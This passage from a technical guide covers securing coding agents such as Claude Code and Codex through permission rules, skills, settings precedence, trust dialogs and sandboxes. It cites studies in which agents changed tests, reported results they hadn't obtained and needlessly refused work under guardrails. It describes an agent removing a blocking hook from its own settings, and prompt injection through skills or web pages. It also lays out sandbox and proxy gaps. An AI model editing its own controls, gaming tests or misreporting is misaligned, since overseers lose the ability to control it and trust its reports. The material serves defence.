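The `paths` field controls only when a skill loads, so a skill tied to `docs/` can still lead the agent to edit files elsewhere. By contrast, the `hooks` field lets a skill include an enforced check. The check starts only when somebody invokes the skill, so it doesn't cover anything the agent did earlier in the session.

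Small mistakes in the frontmatter can switch these limits off. Claude Code ignores field names it doesn't recognise, without reporting an error. Skills use `disallowed-tools` and subagent files use `disallowedTools`, so a line copied from one to the other has no effect. If the frontmatter contains a syntax error, Claude Code loads the skill with none of its fields set, including `disable-model-invocation`. The command `claude plugin validate` finds syntax errors.

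### Subagents with fewer tools

The definition of a subagent, a helper agent that handles one subtask, can include a `tools` field, which limits the subagent to the tools listed. A subagent with `tools: Read, Grep, Glob` has no tool for editing files or running commands throughout its run. But if the definition turns on `memory`, which lets the subagent keep notes between conversations, Claude Code automatically enables Read, Write and Edit, so a reviewer that was meant to be read-only can write files.

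The restriction applies to whole tools. According to Anthropic, putting `Bash(git push *)` in a subagent's `disallowedTools` removes the entire shell tool, not just `git push`. To block only pushes, a developer has to add a deny rule to the settings, and that rule applies to the main agent and all its subagents.

A subagent with a shell can write to files even without file-editing tools, if the permission check allows the command. Anthropic's documentation gives an example of a subagent with the tools Read, Grep, Glob and Bash, and states that it can't edit or write files. That is true of the file tools, but not of Bash. A reviewer that must not change anything should have either no shell or a hook that limits shell commands. Anthropic shows a hook that lets a database subagent run queries but blocks write operations.

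A subagent's definition can also specify a permission mode, but Claude Code ignores it when the main conversation is in auto, accept-edits or bypass mode. Because auto mode is the default, a subagent set to Manual will often run in auto mode. The tool list is the more reliable limit because it doesn't depend on the mode.

None of this restricts the main agent, which may do the subtask itself or continue with its full set of tools after the subagent has finished. A developer can apply the limits to the whole session by starting it under a subagent's definition with the `--agent` option.

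### A release skill that must not publish

Suppose a team wants an agent to read the Git history and draft a changelog entry, but never to publish the package. The team could write this skill:

```markdown
---
name: draft-changelog
description: Drafts the next changelog entry from the Git history.
disable-model-invocation: true
allowed-tools: Bash(git fetch --tags) Bash(git log *)
---

Never run npm publish.
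Find the latest release tag and read the commits since then.
Add an entry for them to CHANGELOG.md and change no other file.
```

Claude Code enforces the third line of the frontmatter, so the skill starts only when a developer asks for it. The `allowed-tools` line lets the agent fetch the release tags and read the history without asking for permission. Neither line affects publishing.

Suppose the agent finishes the entry, finds a release checklist in the project, and proposes running `npm publish`. The skill's first instruction forbids this, but it works only if the model follows it. If the model doesn't, and no permission rule matches the command, the outcome depends on the permission mode. If the developer once approved all `npm` commands to avoid prompts during testing, `npm publish` runs without a prompt even in Manual mode.

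The ban on publishing therefore belongs in the project's settings:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Bash(npm publish)", "Bash(npm publish *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

Yan uses "Never run npm publish" as an example of a written rule that a deny rule can match. The ask rule is there because some projects publish automatically when someone pushes a release tag. These rules apply in every session, even if the skill hasn't loaded. If the team wants the agent to publish on other occasions, it can move `npm publish` to the ask list. A project script that publishes under another name needs its own rule.

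"Change no other file" is harder to enforce. Claude Code's deny rules have no exceptions, so the team can't deny all edits and then allow one file. A hook in the skill's frontmatter could refuse any edit outside `CHANGELOG.md`, but it would stay active until the session ended and block the developer's next task too. The simplest solution is to draft the changelog in its own session. Reviewing the changed files before committing them would also catch most unwanted edits, which, unlike publishing, are easy to reverse at that point.

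A stricter version of the skill gives the model no shell while it writes the entry. The skill can collect the history with an injected `git log` command, then use `context: fork` to hand the text to a subagent that has only the Read and Edit tools. The subagent could write the entry but not run `npm publish`. The main agent still has a shell, so the team should keep the deny rule. Anthropic also combines injected commands with a read-only subagent in an example for summarising proposed code changes.

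### Guardrails written as skills

A skill can also try to prevent mistakes in general instead of describing one task. *AgentGuard* tested this by turning records of past failures into guardrail skills. From a collection of 642 failures by coding agents on 382 tasks, the researchers used 461 failures on 282 tasks to write the guardrails and kept 100 other tasks for the test.

They first reduced each failure to a short finding that recorded the situation, action, result and evidence. They then turned the findings into conditional rules and merged the duplicates, which left 15 guardrails. Each guardrail states when it applies, what the agent must not do, any exception, and what to do instead. For example, if a test exposes a bug in the program, the agent must not change the test to make it pass unless it was asked to. Instead, it should fix the program and rerun the test. To save context, a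 main skill identifies the kind of work and loads only the guardrails for it.

The researchers designed one step in each multi-step test task to cause trouble. That step might contain an unsafe request, refer to a command that didn't exist, or be too ambiguous to carry out without asking. Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted every task three times without the guardrails and three times with them.

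| Outcome | Without guardrails (300 runs) | With guardrails (300 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Handled the troublesome step correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Completed all the legitimate work | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Refused or abandoned legitimate work unnecessarily | 0% | 19.3% |
| Correct in every respect | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The drop in abnormal actions is large and very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). But besides unsafe actions, "abnormal" includes changing unrelated files and reporting results the agent hadn't obtained. *AgentGuard* gives no separate rate for destructive commands, so the table doesn't show how much less often the agent would have deleted or published something.

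The effect on legitimate work is less certain. The fall from 49.0% to 42.0% was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of three, so the result does not rule out a loss. With the guardrails, the agent also needlessly refused or dropped legitimate work in 58 runs, which it never did without them. Reviewers who judged the guardrails' effect on each run found a safety benefit in 129 of the 300 runs, and in 100 of those the agent lost no legitimate work. The guardrails made each run cost about 2.5% more and take about 3.9% longer.

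The result may not carry over to ordinary work. The researchers chose tasks likely to provoke failures, so 69.0% is not a normal failure rate. The test tasks came from the same collection as the failures behind the guardrails, and all the runs used the same software project. The reviewers could also tell which runs had guardrails, because the added instructions appeared in the records. The researchers did not test a plain instruction file containing similar rules, so the improvement may have nothing to do with the skill format.

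The guardrails remain advisory, because they only add text to the context and don't change permissions or intercept tool calls. Abnormal actions still occurred in 80 of the 300 guarded runs, and in 33 of the 100 tasks they occurred at least once with guardrails and at least once without. A team might reasonably use such skills to reduce common errors that are hard to write permission rules against, such as weakened tests and invented results, but shouldn't use them in place of the deny rule for `npm publish`.

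A team can also measure whether its own guardrail skill helps. Anthropic recommends running a few realistic prompts in fresh sessions, first with the skill and then without it. For a guardrail, some of the prompts should be harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, so that the test can also detect unnecessary refusals.

### Skills from other people

A developer who installs somebody else's skill accepts its settings and scripts as well as its advice. The skill's description enters the context at the start of every session, even if nobody uses the skill, unless the skill or the developer's settings hide the description. A malicious author could therefore use either the description or the instructions for prompt injection.

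Anthropic warns that a skill can grant itself broad tool access through `allowed-tools`. That list can also approve the skill's own injected commands, which run before the model can block them unless a deny or ask rule stops them.

If a project contains a skill called `code-review`, it replaces the one that comes with Claude Code. A developer who runs `code-review` in an unfamiliar repository may therefore load a stranger's instructions instead of the ones they expect.

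Most of the skills that Galster and colleagues found had no scripts or other supporting files, so a reviewer often has only one file to read before use. The reviewer should open the file itself rather than a formatted preview, and check `allowed-tools`, any hooks, and any command marked with an exclamation mark. A scanner can find these features, but it would have more trouble judging whether an ordinary instruction is harmful in a particular project. Neither review covers later changes. Claude Code picks up edits to a skill during a session, and a script can download new content each time it runs.

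Organisations can remove some of these risks through managed settings. With `disableSkillShellExecution`, Claude Code replaces injected commands with a short notice, except in skills bundled with the product or supplied by the organisation. With `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`, it ignores `allowed-tools` in personal and project skills, so their tool calls need the usual approval. For skills downloaded from a user's claude.ai account, Claude Code already doesn't run injected commands on the user's own machine. A developer without managed settings can switch off a suspicious project skill in the `/skills` menu, or deny the Skill tool altogether.

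## Who can change the configuration, and why does it matter?

Permission rules, hooks and skills are stored in files, so anyone who can edit those files can change what Claude Code enforces. The deny rule for `npm publish` in the changelog example applies only while it is in the settings. The developer can remove it, and so can a colleague whose change the team merges or, in some circumstances, the agent itself.

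### Which setting wins

Claude Code reads settings at five levels, which Anthropic ranks as follows:

| Level, highest first | Where it is | Whom it affects | Who normally changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed | A system folder, device-management software or Anthropic's servers | Everyone the organisation deploys it to | An administrator |
| Command line | Options at startup | One session | The person or script that starts the session |
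| Project local | `.claude/settings.local.json` | One developer in one project | The developer, or Claude Code when it saves an approval |
| Shared project | `.claude/settings.json` | Everyone with a copy of the repository | Anyone whose change the team merges |
| User | `~/.claude/settings.json` | One developer in all projects | The developer |

The agent runs commands with the developer's rights, so it can write to the last three files in the table unless another control stops it.

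If two levels set the same single value, the value from the higher level applies. Shared project settings rank above user settings, so a repository can override a developer's personal choices. For example, a developer might set `disableAllHooks` to true in their user settings to keep unfamiliar hooks from running. A repository can set it back to false, so Anthropic recommends passing this setting on the command line instead. A repository could presumably also set it to true and switch off the developer's own protective hooks.

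Lists, such as permission rules, work differently because Claude Code combines them. A denial always overrides a permission, so a repository can add permissions but can't remove a developer's denials.

Developers also change these lists when they answer permission prompts. A standing approval for a shell command normally covers the whole repository in future sessions. The terminal saves it in the developer's local file, but the VS Code extension also lets the developer save it in the project's shared file. If the developer chooses the shared file and commits it, the approval applies to the whole team, even if it was given in a hurry.

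### Opening a stranger's project

A repository can include its own instruction file, hooks, skills and declarations of outside tool servers. The model treats the instruction file as guidance from the project's developers, even if the user has never heard of those developers. Hooks are programs that run with the user's permissions, so a malicious one could read or delete private files. Build scripts carry the same risk, but most developers know that building a project runs its code, whereas starting an agent to ask a question about the code seems safer.

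Claude Code's main defence is a trust dialog, which it shows when a developer starts an interactive session in an unfamiliar folder. Until the developer accepts, Claude Code ignores the project's allow rules, requests for access to additional folders, plugin sources and most environment variables. Deny and ask rules apply immediately because they can only restrict the agent. The dialog lists the allow rules and requested folders so the developer can read them before accepting. Coding agent vendors have published security advisories about flaws in how their products handled project-supplied settings, so this kind of protection depends on running an up-to-date version.

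Someone could try to bypass the dialog by committing a `settings.local.json` to the repository, since Claude Code normally treats that file as the developer's own and applies its allow rules without asking. Claude Code therefore checks whether Git tracks the file. If it does, the file came with the repository, and its allow rules also don't apply until the developer trusts the folder. Running Git in an unfamiliar folder can execute code from that folder, so Claude Code runs the check only after the developer has trusted the folder or a parent folder whose trust extends to it, or in a scripted session.

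In the trust dialog, a developer makes one decision for the whole repository, excluding any repositories nested inside it. Claude Code stores that decision by folder, not by version. The developer may later download quite different hooks into the same folder, so reading the configuration once is not enough.

Scripted sessions, started with `claude -p`, never show the dialog. Claude Code skips the project's allow rules in them unless someone has already trusted that exact folder, but other content from the repository can still take effect. Anthropic advises developers to decide beforehand what a repository they didn't write may run. With `--setting-sources user`, Claude Code ignores the project's settings files and its `.mcp.json` file, which declares tool servers. With `--bare`, it ignores the project's hooks, skills, subagents and tool servers, but still applies the project's environment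 variables and some of its helper programs.

An agent that automatically reviews outsiders' code is probably the most exposed, because nobody is there to see a dialog and the proposed change can modify the agent's configuration. Running the agent with its own settings, not those in the proposal, removes much of that risk.

### What a project may not set

Some settings have no effect if they come from a repository, even if the developer trusts it. For example, a repository's settings file can't start a session in auto mode or bypass mode. Before version 2.1.257, it could select bypass mode, so a downloaded repository could switch off nearly all approval prompts. Anthropic doesn't exclude accept-edits mode, so a repository can apparently still start a session where edits and file commands such as `rm` run in the working directory without a prompt.

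Developers can also give auto mode's classifier extra rules about what to block and allow. Anthropic does not let shared project settings supply these rules, because otherwise a stranger could write the classifier's instructions. But project text can still influence the classifier through CLAUDE.md. Anthropic notes that an instruction there such as "never force push" guides both the agent and the classifier. If someone adds a false claim that a certain server is safe for uploads, both receive that claim too. Deny rules and specific ask rules don't have this weakness, because Claude Code applies them without consulting the classifier.

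### Reviewing configuration as code

A team can have a second person review changes to its agent configuration before they are merged, as it would for changes to its program. A single new line in an allow list can matter more than a hundred lines of ordinary code. Hosting services such as GitHub let a team require approval from specific people when certain files change. The requirement should cover the instruction files, the `.claude` folder, `.mcp.json` and any scripts that hooks call.

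Projects that use several agents have more to review. Shanto and colleagues found that 42.2% of the more popular repositories with instruction files kept them in more than one format. They compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic in different formats and found divergent guidance in 16.1%, although no pair contained a direct contradiction. Many of these differences may be deliberate, since fewer than half of the pairs applied to the same part of the project. In one popular application, AGENTS.md specified one tool for checking JavaScript formatting and CLAUDE.md specified another. If a team tightens a safety rule in one file but not the other, some of its agents will keep following the old rule.

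Reviewers also need to notice what the configuration leaves out. Many projects connect their agent to outside tools through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for tool servers. The configuration often names a package to download and run as the server. If it doesn't specify a version, the package can change without any change to the configuration the reviewer approved. An attacker who gained control of the package could then publish an update that runs code on the machine of every developer who later starts the server.

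### How common are risky declarations?

*Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) used a scanner with fixed rules to check one version of each of 3,171 public GitHub repositories for this problem and for overly broad permissions. Of these, 2,660 were setups with at least two kinds of agent configuration, and the other 511 were collections of skills for other people to use.

| Declaration | Setups | Share of setups with that kind of component | Skill collections |
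|---|---|---|---|
| Tool server without a fixed version | 260 (9.8%) | 24.5% | not applicable |
| Broad permission to run programs | 67 (2.5%) | 12.6% | not applicable |
| Broad pre-approval of tools in a skill | 101 (3.8%) | 5.1% | 19 (3.7%) |
| Any of these | 409 (15.4%) | – | 19 (3.7%) |

The study also counted three formatting faults, such as a subagent without a description. With these included, 17.9% of setups and 6.8% of collections had at least one finding.

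The 24.5% is the most useful figure for a team that uses tool servers, because the 9.8% is calculated from a sample that includes many setups without them. Specifying a package's version is an easy fix, but the package may download other packages whose versions can change.

Kapner and colleagues counted declarations in files and didn't test whether an attacker could exploit them, so these rates don't measure how often anyone was harmed. Some of the broad permissions may be deliberate, such as in a container with nothing valuable inside. The scanner could also have missed risky declarations, and nobody checked the repositories it didn't flag. The sample favours projects that advertise their agent tooling and leaves out 1,633 candidates that had only instruction files, so the rate across all repositories with some agent configuration is probably lower.

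The researchers checked their results by repeating the scan with a second program and using a language model to classify disputed cases. One of them also reviewed the classifications by hand, agreeing with 93.3% of the labels overall but only 70.7% of the 157 labels that came from the model. The disputed cases hardly affect the total. The share of setups with a finding would be 18.3% if every disputed case were accepted and 17.8% if all were rejected.

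Both programs made the same error, which was harder to detect. They treated any broad allow rule for `find`, a file-search command, as permission to run arbitrary programs, because `find` can start other commands. In Claude Code, such a rule doesn't cover those uses, so the researchers had to remove 62 findings. The people who built a scanner for permission rules misread one, so an ordinary reviewer could too.

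The study's three security categories concern tool servers, permission settings and skills, although Shanto and colleagues cite it for security risks from instruction files. The study does not estimate how many instruction files contain malicious or dangerous text.

### When the agent edits its own controls

Suppose a hook blocks edits to a project's database migrations, and the agent needs to make such an edit to finish its task. Even without an attacker, the agent might conclude that the configuration is at fault and remove the hook from `.claude/settings.json`. Claude Code reloads hooks and permission rules during a session, so the agent's next edit would go through unchecked. If the developer then commits all the changed files together, the whole team loses the hook. Such a hook does not meet Anderson's condition that nobody can tamper with the check.

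Changes to advisory text can also outlast the session. If a web page misleads the agent into adding a line to CLAUDE.md or to its own notes, later sessions can load that line after the page has left the context. The line may stay there for months, since developers add text to instruction files much more than they delete it. Shanto and colleagues found only one recorded modification for 40.4% of the files in their maintenance analysis.

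Claude Code guards against some of these edits with protected paths, such as `.git` and `.claude`. It does not automatically approve writes to these paths, except in bypass mode and in plan-mode sessions that have bypass mode available. The check also covers shell commands that redirect output to a protected file.

Protected paths have several gaps. If Claude Code asks a person, the protection depends on that person reading the request. Like a permission rule, the check may miss a program that opens the settings file directly. A project's CLAUDE.md usually sits outside the `.claude` folder, so the protection may not cover it. A deny rule for edits to CLAUDE.md and `.claude` partly addresses these gaps, and it still applies in bypass mode. It also blocks the agent's legitimate improvements to those files, so some teams may prefer an ask rule.

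Claude Code triggers a `ConfigChange` event whenever it detects a change to a settings file, so a team can use a hook for that event to log the change or alert somebody. The hook belongs in user or managed settings, because an agent that edits the project's settings could remove a hook defined there.

Storing configuration outside the project helps only if the agent's account can't write to that location. User settings are outside the working directory, so accept-edits mode doesn't approve changes to them. But a program that the agent starts has the developer's rights and could still change them. Writing to the system folder for managed settings normally requires administrator rights. But on Windows Subsystem for Linux, the user can write to the Linux folder that holds the managed settings, so the agent may be able to too.

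### What managed settings leave open

Soldani calls managed policy the only one of these controls that a user cannot unset. This holds within the settings system, where no lower level can loosen a managed value, but Anthropic notes that a developer with administrator rights can edit the managed file itself. Many developers have such rights on their own laptops. Device-management software can restore the file on a schedule, which limits how long an unauthorised change lasts.

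Managed settings also apply only to Claude Code, so they don't bind a developer who opens the same project in another coding agent. Even within Claude Code, a managed settings file on a laptop doesn't apply to a session in Anthropic's cloud, which gets its policy from Anthropic's servers.

An organisation can deliver policies by several methods at once, but by default Claude Code applies only the highest-ranked source that contains a policy and ignores most of what the others contain. Suppose the security team sends a policy from Anthropic's servers and an engineering team installs a file with extra deny rules. Claude Code will ignore those deny rules without a warning. The `/status` command shows which source Claude Code used and any it skipped. Administrators can set Claude Code to merge the sources instead.

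Users' and projects' allow rules still apply alongside a managed policy unless the administrator sets `allowManagedPermissionRulesOnly`. That setting makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules outside the managed settings, including protective ones. The changelog project's deny rule for `npm publish` would then stop working until an administrator copied it into the managed settings. A similar setting, `allowManagedHooksOnly`, blocks hooks from users and projects.

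Claude Code handles errors in managed settings more strictly than errors in hooks. If the managed file contains invalid JSON, Claude Code won't start. If it can't read a managed deny list, it also ignores the policy's allow rules, so they never apply without its deny rules. But if an administrator makes the likely mistake of installing the file so that developers' accounts can't read it, and no other managed source supplies a policy, every session starts without one. Claude Code records the failure in `/status`, so an administrator can check for it by running that command from an ordinary developer's account after installing a policy.

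## What does a sandbox enforce that the other controls cannot?

Permission rules and hooks check a command before it starts, but a sandbox limits which files and servers the command can access while it runs.

### How the operating system applies the limits

A program can open files and make network connections only through the kernel, the core of the operating system. Even without a sandbox, the kernel checks these requests, for instance to keep one user out of another user's private files. An agent's commands normally have the developer's rights, but a sandbox gives the kernel stricter rules for a particular command, and any program that the command starts inherits them.

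On Linux, Claude Code sets up these rules with a tool called bubblewrap, which gives the command its own view of the file system and a separate network with no outside connection. On macOS, it uses Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandbox framework. On both systems, the command can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program that Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each requested server's name against a list of permitted hosts.

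A program that ignores the proxy can't reach the network. This makes the limit hard to avoid, but it also blocks some permitted connections. According to Anthropic, most database clients can't connect from inside the sandbox, even to a permitted host.

### A permitted test that reads a credential file

Suppose a developer has allowed `npm test`, and the code it runs tries to open `~/.aws/credentials`, where Amazon's command-line tools store the keys to a company's cloud account. The code might come from a test the agent just wrote or a package the project downloaded.

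Suppose a test contains code that reads a credentials file. The allow rule matches `npm test`, so the command starts. A pre-call hook receives the same command text, which doesn't mention credentials. An instruction never to read the file doesn't help either, because the model has only proposed running the tests. A deny rule for the file doesn't, by itself, stop code inside the test from reading it.

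With a sandbox, the kernel can refuse the test's request to open the file, whichever command led to it. But Claude Code's sandbox allows this request by default. Sandboxed commands can read almost the whole computer, and Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to protect, so the developer has to name the file to block access to it.

One way is to combine a deny rule with the sandbox in the developer's user settings:

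```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "deny": ["Read(~/.aws/credentials)"]
  },
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds Read deny rules to the limits the operating system applies, so the same line covers both the Read tool and the test. The sandbox's own `denyRead` setting would stop the test but not the Read tool, which runs outside the sandbox.

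The last two settings close gaps in the defaults. If a package the sandbox requires is missing, Claude Code normally runs commands without a sandbox. With `failIfUnavailable` set, it does not start.

The other gap arises when a command fails inside the sandbox, because Claude may propose running it again outside. In Manual mode the developer normally has to approve the second attempt, but an allow rule for the command also approves it. The rule for `npm test` would therefore let the blocked test run again outside the sandbox without a prompt, where it could read the keys. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false prevents this retry.

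Many credentials are stored in environment variables, which a program inherits from the shell that starts it. File rules don't cover these variables, but the separate `sandbox.credentials` setting can remove named ones before each sandboxed command runs.

If the test obtains the keys, the network limits may still keep them on the machine. Anthropic considers both file and network limits necessary. Without network limits, a compromised agent could send out private keys it can read. Without file limits, it could alter system files to gain network access.

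### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

The sandbox is off by default in Claude Code and on by default in Codex. The table compares the defaults on a developer's machine, using Anthropic's current documentation and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Off | On |
| Where sandboxed commands can write | The working directory, a temporary folder for each user, and any folders the developer adds | The workspace, which includes the current directory and temporary folders such as `/tmp` |
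| Network | No hosts permitted in advance, but a person or classifier can approve one | Off, and commands that need it require approval |
| Protected files inside writable folders | Agent settings, skills, hooks, shell startup files, and Git's hooks and configuration | The `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders |
| Windows without a Linux subsystem | No sandbox | Has its own sandbox |

Codex counts `/tmp` as part of the workspace, so its sandbox would allow `rm -rf /tmp/build`, which Claude Code's sandbox would refuse by default.

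OpenAI describes Codex's default limits as restrictions on writing and network access, so they may leave credential files readable. Permission profiles, a newer Codex feature still in beta, can block reads by path or pattern. An example profile from OpenAI blocks reads of every file ending in `.env` and otherwise lets commands read only the project and the system files that common tools need.

Both products protect some files in folders where commands can write, so that a command can't loosen the agent's settings or add a hook that would later run outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, no allow rule can lift this protection, and it holds even if the command starts another program to make the edit. Anthropic's list of protected files doesn't include a project's CLAUDE.md, but a rule that denies edits to that file also applies to sandboxed commands.

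Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, so committing presumably requires leaving the sandbox. Claude Code protects only the parts of the folder that could run code or change Git's behaviour. Letting the agent commit from inside the sandbox is more convenient, but it leaves the project's history writable.

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Permission rules govern the tools for reading and editing files, while hooks and local tool servers run with the developer's full access. The sandbox therefore does not reduce the danger from a tool server connected to a live database.

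### Settings that widen the limits

A sandbox enforces only the limits someone has configured, and setting names can mislead. Yan reported that an `allowedDomains` list in Claude Code "on its own blocks nothing" and that blocking other hosts requires either `strictAllowlist` or a lockdown in managed settings. The name suggests that commands can reach only the listed hosts. Yan also recorded this imprecisely at first and found the mistake when rechecking the documentation.

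The current documentation supports Yan on the need for a stricter setting, but even without one, the list determines which connections need no further approval. If a command tries to reach an unlisted host in Manual mode, Claude Code asks the developer. In auto mode, Claude names the hosts that a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. In bypass mode, commands can reach unlisted hosts without approval. With `strictAllowlist` or the managed lockdown, the proxy blocks unlisted hosts in every mode.

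A team can't turn on `strictAllowlist` by committing it to the repository, because Claude Code ignores it in project settings. Each developer has to set it personally or pass it at startup, or an administrator has to add it to the managed settings.

Bypass mode also lets Claude retry a failed command outside the sandbox without a prompt. A developer who turns on the sandbox, skips all approval and changes nothing else has much weaker protection than the name suggests, because commands can reach unlisted hosts and a command blocked by a file limit can run again without that limit.

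Some exceptions exist because a tool, such as the container program Docker, doesn't work inside the sandbox. A developer can add Docker commands to `excludedCommands`, and Claude Code then runs them outside the sandbox with the developer's full access. If an excluded program takes its instructions from a project file, the agent can edit that file to change what the program does outside the sandbox. If a tool only needs one more folder or host, permitting that is safer than excluding the whole tool.

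Codex has similar pitfalls. Commands with network access can reach any server directly unless the developer also enables Codex's network proxy. The older sandbox settings also don't combine with permission profiles. If any loaded configuration file contains `sandbox_mode`, Codex normally uses the older settings and ignores the selected profile, including any rules that protect `.env` files. If an organisation has set a list of permitted profiles, Codex uses profiles instead.

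A developer can test whether the limits apply in Claude Code by asking the agent to create an empty file in the home directory and declining any offer to retry. By default, a sandboxed command shouldn't be able to create that file. Typing the command at Claude Code's own shell prompt isn't a good test, because such commands usually run outside the sandbox.

### Fewer permission prompts

When the sandbox is on, Claude Code approves sandboxed commands automatically by default, on the reasoning that the sandbox already limits the damage they can do. According to TrueFoundry, a vendor of enterprise AI software, permission prompts fell by 84% in Anthropic's internal testing.

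The figure counts interruptions, not how much harm the agent caused. It also dates from the sandbox's release in October 2025, before auto mode existed. Developers who now use auto mode already see far fewer prompts, so the sandbox probably removes fewer for them. Still, a large reduction is valuable if people read the remaining prompts more carefully. The experiment in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands suggests that a long series of prompts provides little protection.

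With automatic approval on, commands that change files inside the sandbox run without a prompt, even in Manual mode. An agent could therefore delete a project folder of uncommitted work that a prompt would have given the developer a chance to save.

Developers can keep the ordinary prompts while using the sandbox, but they then lose most of the convenience. It is usually better to add ask rules for the few commands that matter, such as `Bash(rm *)` or `Bash(git push *)`. Claude Code still follows a rule that names a specific command when that command runs in the sandbox, but it skips a rule that covers all shell commands, except in plan mode.

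### Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines

Claude Code and Codex use process sandboxes, which restrict programs running directly on the developer's machine. A container gives programs their own set of files and usually their own network, but shares the host machine's kernel. A virtual machine runs a complete operating system with its own kernel.

| Method | What it shares with the host | Cost to the developer | What a mistake can expose |
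|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The kernel, the installed programs and any files the settings leave open | Little to install, but some tools fail | Real files on the developer's machine, if a path is too broad |
| Container | The kernel and any folders the developer connects | Someone has to build and update an environment with the project's tools | The connected folders, credentials inside the container, or the whole host if commands can control Docker |
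| Virtual machine | The hardware, in most setups, and any folders or credentials passed in | Usually more memory and a slower start, plus a second system to maintain | The shared folders and credentials |

A malicious program might use a security flaw in the kernel to escape from a process sandbox or a container, since both rely on the kernel they share with the host to enforce their limits. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who takes it over would normally still have to get through the software that separates the virtual machine from the host. Anthropic therefore describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation.

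For ordinary agent mistakes, which files and credentials the agent can reach often matters more than kernel isolation, so a well-configured process sandbox can be safer than a carelessly configured virtual machine. A virtual machine doesn't protect a home directory that the developer has shared with it, or a production password copied into it. Similarly, an agent in a container effectively has access to the host if it can reach Docker's control socket, which programs use to send Docker commands.

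A developer can run the entire agent inside a container or virtual machine. Unlike Claude Code's built-in sandbox, that boundary also covers the agent's file tools, hooks and local tool servers. Anthropic offers a lighter alternative called the sandbox runtime, which puts the whole agent in a process sandbox. It is a research preview, and on Linux it fixes its list of protected files at launch, so it doesn't protect the Git hooks of any repository the agent creates or downloads later.

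OpenAI warns that if Codex runs without its own sandbox inside a development container, a malicious project can send out anything available there, including Codex's credentials. It recommends this setup only for repositories the developer trusts. A container protects better against an untrusted project if it holds no valuable secrets and a firewall limits its connections.

Developers can also put a process sandbox inside a container, but the container may block operations that the sandbox needs. Claude Code has a weaker sandbox mode for this case, and Anthropic advises using it only when the container already provides the necessary isolation.

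Developers don't have to do this setup for hosted sessions. Anthropic's cloud sessions run in virtual machines with a default list of permitted hosts. Codex's cloud service uses containers, normally turns the network off while the agent works, and removes configured secrets before the agent starts. The project can therefore use a secret to install its dependencies without the agent ever receiving it.

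### Isolation in eleven agents

Many agents have no isolation. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eleven systems and found some form of isolation in six. They examined versions from July 2026, except for Claude Code, for which the newest source code available to them was from March. The last column lists other controls they described.

| Agent | Isolation it ships | Other controls on commands |
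|---|---|---|
| Codex | Process sandbox for Linux, macOS and Windows | Rules, hooks and an optional model as reviewer |
| Gemini CLI | Process sandbox for the same systems, or a container | Asks about each tool call in its default mode |
| Claude Code | Optional process sandbox | Permission rules, modes and hooks |
| OpenHands | Containers or remote machines | Rates the risk of actions and can require confirmation |
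| Mini-SWE-Agent | Containers or bubblewrap, as options | Limits on cost, time and number of steps |
| Hermes | Containers or remote machines, but nothing for local commands | Blocks a short list of catastrophic commands and checks for other dangerous ones |
| Mistral Vibe | None | Permission rules and prompts, with common read-only commands approved in advance |
| OpenCode | None | Allows most actions inside the project and asks about files outside it |
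| Pi | None built in, but extensions can add it | Runs tool calls without asking |
| Aider | None | Can ask for confirmation |
| OpenClaw | None | Requires approval for some actions |

OpenClaw is a general assistant that passes coding work to other agents, so the fairer count is six of ten coding agents. These counts show what the code contains. Barbaste and colleagues didn't test how well any of the sandboxes work, and a sandbox in the code may be turned off.

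Some of the agents without isolation are large projects. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode about 578,000, and neither restricts local commands through the operating system. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that sandboxing takes a lot of work, but that whether to do it is a choice about where to spend effort. Hermes's developers put much of their effort into scanning text for prompt injection, and OpenCode's put theirs into parsing commands.

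Pi's developers justify leaving out a sandbox by warning in their documentation that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The misleading settings in Claude Code and Codex give this concern some support. But the concern is a better argument for clear defaults than for omitting a sandbox, because without one, Pi's tools run with all of the user's permissions. Developers who know this can run Pi in a container or add an isolation extension, but those who don't are protected by neither operating-system restrictions nor permission prompts.

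Hermes skips its check for dangerous commands when they run in a container, but turns the check back on if the container has access to a folder on the host. This is sensible because deleting everything in a disposable container does little harm, while the same command could destroy real work in a connected folder.

### Harmful actions inside the limits

A sandbox can't distinguish a good change from a bad one in a folder where the agent is allowed to write. The kernel handles deleting old build files and deleting the only copy of a dataset as the same operation. It also handles an edit that removes a login check the same way as one that repairs it.

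Permission rules help with recognisable commands, such as those that delete files. A hook can check an edit before it happens and block it if it changes a protected test. Neither can evaluate every change to ordinary code, so developers still have to review those changes. Version control can undo most mistakes, but it can't recover files that were never committed.

Bad code can also cause harm after it leaves the sandbox. If the agent adds a faulty cleanup command to a build script, the command may be harmless inside the sandbox but do damage when the developer later runs the script in an ordinary terminal, where it has full access. Protecting Git hooks and editor settings prevents some of the least visible cases, but an agent that writes software must be able to change code that people will later run. Teams therefore need to review build scripts and other automation before running them outside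 the sandbox.

Network limits have a similar weakness. If a developer permits `github.com` so that the agent can download packages, the agent may also be able to upload private code to somebody else's repository. Claude Code's proxy checks the host's name and doesn't normally decrypt the traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from an upload. Anthropic also warns that, because the proxy relies on the name the program supplies, the program may be able to connect to hosts that aren't on the allowed list.

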